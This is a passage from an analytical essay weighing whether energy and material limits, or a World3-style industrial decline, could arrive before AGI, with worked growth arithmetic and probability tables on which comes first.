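Ozone depletion is the usual example of a sink problem that people managed. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. As with plastic, manufacturers paid nothing for the damage. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely.

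British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then, DuPont had resumed its research on substitutes for the chemicals responsible. Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the protocol controls, but scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone to recover fully until about 2066, more than ninety years after the first warning in 1974.

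The replacements chemists invented were essential, but they had a market only because governments were going to restrict the old products. The treaty therefore belongs in any explanation that cites ozone as proof that innovation overcomes limits. The ozone negotiators also had advantages that the plastics talks lack. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and some of those companies could profit from selling the replacements.

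### Crawford's defence of innovation

Crawford argues that there are no "natural" resources, because a material becomes a resource only when people know how to use it. Iron ore is useless to someone who cannot smelt it, and sand became much more valuable once people could make chips from it. Each resource is a solution to some problem, and people can replace it when a better solution appears. On this view, a process only has to last until somebody invents its successor, so Crawford's defence does not depend on a perfect record.

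So many forecasts of shortage failed because they measured the supply of one resource, when people needed what it provided. Jevons counted coal, but British factories needed heat and motion, which other fuels could also supply. Similarly, an AI developer who runs short of one kind of memory chip needs only some way to store numbers and move them quickly.

He also concedes that infinite growth on a finite planet is impossible, but says there is so much room left that the limit need not affect present decisions. He gives the known or estimated deposits of iron, copper, aluminium, nickel and lithium as almost 100 times current annual use or more. That may be less comforting than it sounds, because a stock of exactly 100 years' use at today's rate would last only 47 years if use grew by 3 per cent a year. Crawford can point out that estimates of what is available also tend to grow, as those of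 copper reserves have since 1970. His case therefore depends on knowledge continuing to grow, and he names stagnation, not depletion, as the real danger.

Bloom and co-authors' findings are therefore a more serious problem for Crawford than lower ore grades are. If new knowledge takes more and more research to produce, a successor may arrive late. Still, to answer a sceptic who says "never", Crawford only needs innovation to continue long enough to meet the requirements of AGI, not to keep its present pace forever.

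### Using AI to lift the limits on AI

AGI would have to exist before it could solve shortages of energy and materials. Some optimists expect it to solve them, for example by making fusion power practical. That may be a reason to want AGI, but it does not answer the claim that those shortages will prevent AGI from being built.

AI that falls short of AGI can help to overcome resource limits, so counting on help from AI does not require assuming that AGI already exists. Suppose that AGI requires 100 units of computing and the available power supports only 80. If existing AI systems help engineers to do the same computing with 25 per cent less power, the same supply supports 80 ÷ 0.75, or about 107 units, which is enough for AGI.

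The size of such gains has to be measured in actual systems. Google reported in 2016 that an AI system from its DeepMind laboratory had cut the energy used for cooling at its data centres by up to 40 per cent. If cooling takes a tenth of a site's electricity, a 40 per cent cut saves 4 per cent of the total, which is useful but small. AI agents now also help write the programs that run on chips, as Fu and Dettmers both reported. If agents can do the work of many researchers, they could offset some of the decline that Bloom and co-authors measured, though the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did poorly at open-ended research.

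A sceptic can make the same mistake in reverse, by assuming that resource limits will stop AI from improving, and that the limits will hold because AI will not be good enough to help overcome them. Both sides need independent evidence of how much AI can improve before the shortage becomes severe.

### When the historical reply applies

The success of past innovation is a better guide to some limits than to others. In the checklist below, each "yes" makes the historical reply stronger. A "no" means that the cases of coal, nitrogen and copper provide little evidence about the limit, which may still be overcome. The answers for electricity and carbon dioxide show how the questions apply to a source and a sink.

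| Question | Electricity for data centres | Carbon dioxide in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Do users pay more as the resource or sink gets scarcer? | Yes, in most markets | Only where governments charge for emissions |
| Can the people harmed by the shortage remedy it themselves? | Largely, by building power stations or using better chips | No, because many countries have to act |
| Does a substitute already work, even at a higher cost? | Yes: gas, solar and nuclear power can replace one another in part | Yes for most electricity, less so for cement and long flights |
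| Is current practice still far from the physical limit? | Yes, for both chips and power supply | Yes, since sunlight supplies far more energy than people use |
| Can the remedy spread before the shortage does lasting damage to industry? | Probably, since most waits are ten years or less | Uncertain, because warming continues while countries cut emissions |
| Does the remedy work without AGI? | Yes | Yes |

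## Could industrial decline come before AGI?

The resource argument is strongest in its indirect form, where material limits would damage the industry that AI depends on. Developers could not get what they need by outbidding other buyers if their suppliers were also failing. AGI would then have to be built before industry declined too far to support it.

### How World3 produces a collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) used a computer model called World3 to study possible industrial decline. The book came from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and industrialists. The model simulates population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farming, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100.

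Growth in World3 leads to more growth, since more people have more children and more factories make more goods, some of which are used to build new factories. But industry also uses up the best mines and wells, so it needs more and more capital to get the same amount of material.

A small example shows how this turns growth into decline. Suppose an economy has machines worth 300, which make goods worth 100 a year. Each year, machines worth 20 wear out. Consumers, farms and public services take 65 of the 100. How the other 35 is used depends on the cost of obtaining resources.

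| Cost of obtaining resources | Left to invest | Change in machines after wear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | +10 |
| 15 | 20 | 0 |
| 25 | 10 | −10 |

In the last row, the economy has fewer machines each year and poorer deposits to work with, so the decline reinforces itself, as the growth did. Farms then lose the fertiliser and fuel that industry supplied. In World3, population keeps rising for a while after output starts to fall, until lack of food and health care raises the death rate.

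This happens in the "standard run", which assumes no great change in how people behave and a 250-year supply of resources at the 1970 rate of use. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources, industry grew for a few more years and then collapsed because of pollution. When they also added enough recycling to cut the need for new material to a quarter, pollution ended growth again, and population fell further than before.

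These runs are a serious answer to people who cite coal or copper as proof that innovation overcomes limits, because lifting one limit may only allow the economy to grow until it meets another. Meadows and colleagues said that without major change, population and industrial growth would "certainly stop within the next century". However, they called the exact timing of events in the standard run "not meaningful".

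### Comparing World3 with fifty years of data

In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from a later version of World3. She counted the variables for which each scenario came closest to the data, allowing ties.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Outcome | Times closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past patterns continue | Collapse from depleted resources | 4 |
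| Business as usual 2 | The same, with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptional technical progress | Moderate declines, no collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, plus smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

For two variables, no scenario was close enough to count as a match. In both of the best-fitting scenarios, growth stops within about a decade of 2020, but only one ends in collapse. Earlier comparisons by Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, had found the original business-as-usual scenario closest.

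Herrington points out that the four scenarios hardly differ before 2020, the period most of her data come from. A close match to the rising part of a curve gives little evidence about whether it will later fall. Pollution was also hard to measure. She used carbon dioxide and plastic production as proxies, and World3's figure was about 20 per cent too low for one and more than 60 per cent too high for the other.

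Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted the model to fit the data in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023). They selected 35 of its parameters, and a program changed them one at a time, keeping whichever value most reduced the total error. The final error was 18 per cent lower than in the business-as-usual scenario. In the recalibrated model, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

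Several of the fitted values behind that date are hard to believe. The share of the working-age population in the labour force rises from 75 to 102 per cent, which is impossible. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to more than a century. The model fits industrial output much better than before, but its error for human welfare doubles. A program that can adjust many parameters can improve the total fit with values that make no physical sense.

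Nebel and colleagues warn readers not to rely on the timing of the peak. They also think the model is valid only up to the peak, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse, while World3 keeps the relationships between its variables fixed. Some of the early signs they cite, declines in education and human development, began around the Covid-19 pandemic, a short-term shock that the model cannot reproduce. World electricity demand grew by 3 per cent in 2025, so a general industrial collapse had not begun by then, though the period they give runs to 2030.

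### What critics say about the model

Economists objected to World3 from the start. Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen argued that it left out how rising prices help end shortages. This criticism does not apply to a separate model of chromium in the same book, in which Meadows and colleagues included rising prices, better mining technology and substitution. In that model, chromium remained affordable for about 125 years, and doubling the known reserves added only 20 more.

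Prices are also a weaker defence against pollution, since polluters often pay nothing. Herrington, who is sympathetic to the book, cites evidence that taxes do not cover the social costs of pollution. Solow expected scarcity and pollution to bring higher prices, more regulation and higher taxes, but so far governments have done only part of this.

Other critics found that small changes in some parameters greatly altered World3's results. Turner repeated their tests and found the same sensitivity, but the model still produced overshoot and collapse. This supports the claim that collapse does not depend on one particular set of parameter values. It gives less support to the equations themselves, because changing the parameters does not test whether the real economy is structured like the model.

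Herrington also corrects the common claim that the book predicted the world would run out of resources by 1990. No scenario in the book shows a downturn before 2000. The claim may come partly from a table showing that gold would last nine years and copper 21 if use kept growing and known reserves did not increase. The same table showed copper lasting 48 years with five times the reserves, so it was illustrating how growing use affects a fixed stock.

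Even if World3 is correct, it does not show that industrial decline would prevent AGI, because the model does not include chips or computers. World industrial output has roughly doubled since the turn of the century. If it fell by half, it would return to about its level in 2000, when the world already made chips that were advanced for their time. A disorderly decline could do more harm than this comparison suggests, since chipmakers depend on specialised suppliers in many countries. But a sceptic still has to show that chipmaking would fail, which a fall in total output does not establish.

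### What crossing a planetary boundary predicts

The planetary-boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced in 2009, is a newer way to judge how much strain the Earth can take. It sets safe limits for nine natural processes, such as the climate and the flow of nutrients through soil and water. Planetary Health Check (2026), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine limits.

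Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) reports that four of the seven transgressed boundaries are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the living world, disrupted nutrient flows, and synthetic substances such as plastics. The other three, land use, fresh water and ocean acidification, are in a zone of increasing risk. The ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their global limits, though particles exceed safe levels in some regions, such as South Asia.

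NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* (2026) explains that crossing a boundary raises the risk of large and perhaps irreversible change but doesn't necessarily cause immediate catastrophe. The framework includes no date for a collapse and no forecast of industrial output. The world passed the framework's limit for carbon dioxide in the air, 350 parts per million, in the late 1980s, and nearly all of the modern chip industry's growth has come since then.

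That record does not show that crossing the boundaries is safe. Delayed harm makes overshoot possible, because people keep expanding while the damage builds up. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that all seven crossed boundaries are at their worst recorded levels. It also describes a worry that heat, drought and fire are making forests and soils absorb less carbon dioxide. If so, the same emissions will warm the climate more.

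The assessment therefore supports the claim that humanity is already hitting material limits, and is a reason to think serious decline is more likely. It does not show how much more likely, or whether the decline would reach the industries that AI needs.

### How quickly growth uses up a stock

Part of the fear of decline comes from the arithmetic of exponential growth. Let D be the amount of a resource that people use in a year, and suppose the stock would last N years at that rate. If use grows continuously at a rate r, the total used after t years is

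D × (e^(rt) − 1) ÷ r.

The stock runs out when this equals N × D. Dividing both sides by D and solving for t gives

t = (1/r) ln(1 + rN).

If N is 1,000 years, the depletion time at 3 per cent growth is ln(31) ÷ 0.03, or about 114 years. At 15 per cent it is ln(151) ÷ 0.15, or about 33 years.

| Growth in use | A 1,000-year supply lasts | A 2,000-year supply lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 years | 2,000 years |
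| 1% | 240 years | 304 years |
| 3% | 114 years | 137 years |
| 15% | 33 years | 38 years |

Doubling the known supply of a resource delays its exhaustion very little when use grows quickly. Meadows and colleagues calculated that a supply of chromium that would last 420 years at constant use would last only 95 if use grew by 2.6 per cent a year.

Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan business school and Steven Smith of the space company Blue Origin apply this reasoning to energy in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026). They list coal, oil, gas and uranium resources totalling about 644,000 exajoules, nearly 90 per cent of it coal. The world uses 633 exajoules a year, so N is about 1,000 years.

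They argue that AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3 to 15 per cent a year, and in their simple calculations they apply the higher rate to all energy use. The deuterium in the oceans, which could fuel fusion, would meet present demand for 25 billion years, but would run out in about 680 years if demand grew by 3 per cent a year and in about 147 years if it grew by 15 per cent.

The mathematics is correct, but 15 per cent growth in all energy use is not a realistic forecast. Nachtrieb and Smith's figures for AI cover all data-centre capacity, much of which does other work, and data centres use only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. If data centres instead grew at 15 per cent a year from their 2025 consumption, while all other energy use grew at 2 per cent, the same coal, oil, gas and uranium would last about 72 years. By then, data centres alone would use nearly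 130 times as much energy as the whole world does now.

Data centres on that scale would run into other limits first, including their waste heat. Nachtrieb and Smith mention several things that might slow the growth sooner, such as higher electricity prices and more efficient computing. Their calculation is also an odd one for an AGI sceptic to cite, because in it the energy runs out only after AI has expanded enormously.

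Murphy makes a similar calculation for the whole economy. At 2.3 per cent a year, energy use grows tenfold each century. Starting from 18 terawatts, after roughly 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and after about 1,300 it would exceed the Sun's entire output. Waste heat would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy.

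He presents these dates as proof that growth in energy use must end, though he expects it to end much sooner. He also argues that the economy cannot keep growing for long by shifting to services that need few materials. If half of the economy depends on physical resources today, and those resources stay fixed while the total grows tenfold in a century, the physical share falls to 5 per cent, and to 0.5 per cent after another century. Food and energy would then be almost free, which makes no sense for things that everyone needs and nobody can produce more of.

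An economy that stops growing can still run the data centres and chip factories it has, so decline is the greater danger. Murphy fears that decline could quickly follow the end of growth, since people invest partly because they expect growth and may stop investing when they no longer expect it. AI companies would be vulnerable to this because they are borrowing heavily to build for customers they expect to have later.

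### A race between AGI and decline

If decline is possible and AGI is too, the order in which they arrive matters. Let a be the chance that AGI arrives in any given year, and d the chance that industry declines so far that nobody can continue the work. If neither has happened yet, the chance that both stay away for another year is about 1 − a − d. The chance that AGI comes first is therefore

a + (1 − a − d)a + (1 − a − d)²a + … = a ÷ (a + d).

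If an event has the same chance of happening each year and a median waiting time of T years, that yearly chance is about 0.693 ÷ T. If the median wait is 20 years for AGI and 50 years for industrial decline, their yearly chances are about 3.5 per cent and 1.4 per cent. The probability that AGI comes first is then 3.5 ÷ (3.5 + 1.4), or about 71 per cent.

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", predicts some of the earliest dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. At that pace, a system that can do a day's work could do a year's work after eight doublings, or about three years. This section uses a median of five years to roughly represent forecasts of this kind, though that is not the group's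 own figure.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a strong forecasting record, reports much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does arrive by then. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

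The 2050 date is a median only for futures in which AGI arrives this century. Taken together, the two answers imply a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100. A constant yearly chance of slightly over 2 per cent fits both and gives a median of about 32 years from now. (Combining the median answers to separate questions in this way is only approximate.)

No comparable forecast exists for industrial decline. Someone who takes the World3 studies almost at face value might estimate a median time to decline of ten years. One might infer a median of roughly 200 years from the 250 years of industrial society without a worldwide collapse, though survivors would see such a record even if the risk had been high. The table gives the chance that AGI comes first.

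| Median for AGI | Decline: 10 years | Decline: 50 years | Decline: 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| 20 years | 33% | 71% | 91% |
| 32 years | 24% | 61% | 86% |

A sceptic who expects industrial decline within a decade or so can reasonably think it will come before AGI, unless AGI is very near. If the median time to decline is 50 years or more, AGI is more likely than decline to come first in every row.

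### Why the real chances are not constant

The yearly chance of decline probably changes over time. World3 projects decades of growth before decline. If decline were certain to come in exactly 50 years, and the median time to AGI were 20 years, AGI would arrive first with a probability of 1 − 0.5^2.5, or 82 per cent, compared with 71 per cent if the yearly chance of decline were constant.

The chance of AGI arriving in a given year will change too. It may be higher in the next few years than later, because developers are multiplying their computing power at a rate they cannot sustain for long. If AGI has not arrived by 2045, that would also be evidence that it is harder than most forecasters thought.

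Uncertainty about how hard AGI is to build can lower the odds that it arrives before industrial decline. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be fairly easy, with a median arrival time of ten years, or very hard, with a median of 200. The overall median is still about 32 years. If the median time to decline is 50 years, AGI comes first 83 per cent of the time in the easy case and 20 per cent in the hard one, for an average of 52 per cent. With the same overall medians but a constant yearly chance of AGI, the figure was 61 per cent.

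Industrial decline and AGI are also not independent events. A weakening economy would cut AI budgets years before it stopped chip production, so the chance of AGI would fall as the chance of decline rose. AI itself could make decline more likely, for example by increasing carbon emissions or provoking a war over chips. It could also help engineers find cheaper energy and postpone decline. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, so figures such as 71 per cent are useful mainly for showing how much each assumption matters.

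### Would a decline be permanent?

Industrial decline before AGI would not mean that AGI is never built, because a society that recovers could try again. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people would probably rebuild even after a catastrophe that killed most of the population. Survivors would have crops that earlier generations had bred, as well as books, tools and the knowledge that an industrial society is possible.

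MacAskill sees the loss of easily reached fossil fuels as a serious threat to industrial recovery. Britain industrialised on coal that miners could reach with simple equipment, and a later society might find only deposits that require modern machines. He therefore counts recovery as another reason to leave coal in the ground.

The amount of coal needed is uncertain, but early industry used little by modern standards. Britain mined 84 million tons in 1861, and the world now uses about 75 times as much each year. Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's coal resources at 20.8 trillion tonnes. If simple mines could reach only 1 per cent of that, they could sustain Britain's 1861 output for almost 2,500 years. But much of the coal is deep or of poor quality, and several industrialising countries would use it faster.

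A decline would also tend to leave some fuel in the ground, because failing industries stop extracting it. If pollution caused the collapse, as in World3's run with doubled resources, the collapse might leave behind much coal and a damaged climate. Survivors would find refined metals in buildings and cables. They could use charcoal for heat, as some Brazilian ironworks still do, and dams for power. Relying on these sources would make rebuilding industry slower and more expensive, but not obviously impossible.

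There is little history to show whether industry would recover after a collapse. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Recovery can also take a very long time. Ancient Rome had perhaps a million people, and no European city was that large again until London around 1800. Chipmaking would be especially hard to restore, because much of the skill is known only to the people who do the work. Still, if people survived, a delay of a thousand years would not mean that AGI would never be built.

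The race calculation can include recovery. Let q be the share of declines from which industry never recovers. If societies that do recover face the same yearly chances as before, only permanent declines count towards "never", and these occur at a rate of dq. The chance that nobody ever builds AGI is then

dq ÷ (a + dq).

| Medians for AGI and decline | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
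| 5 and 50 years | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 20 and 50 years | 4% | 17% | 29% |
| 32 and 50 years | 6% | 24% | 39% |
| 32 and 10 years | 24% | 62% | 76% |

A permanent collapse has to be more likely each year than AGI for "never" to be the more likely outcome. Among these examples, that happens only when AGI is slow to arrive, industrial decline starts soon, and recovery fails at least half the time.
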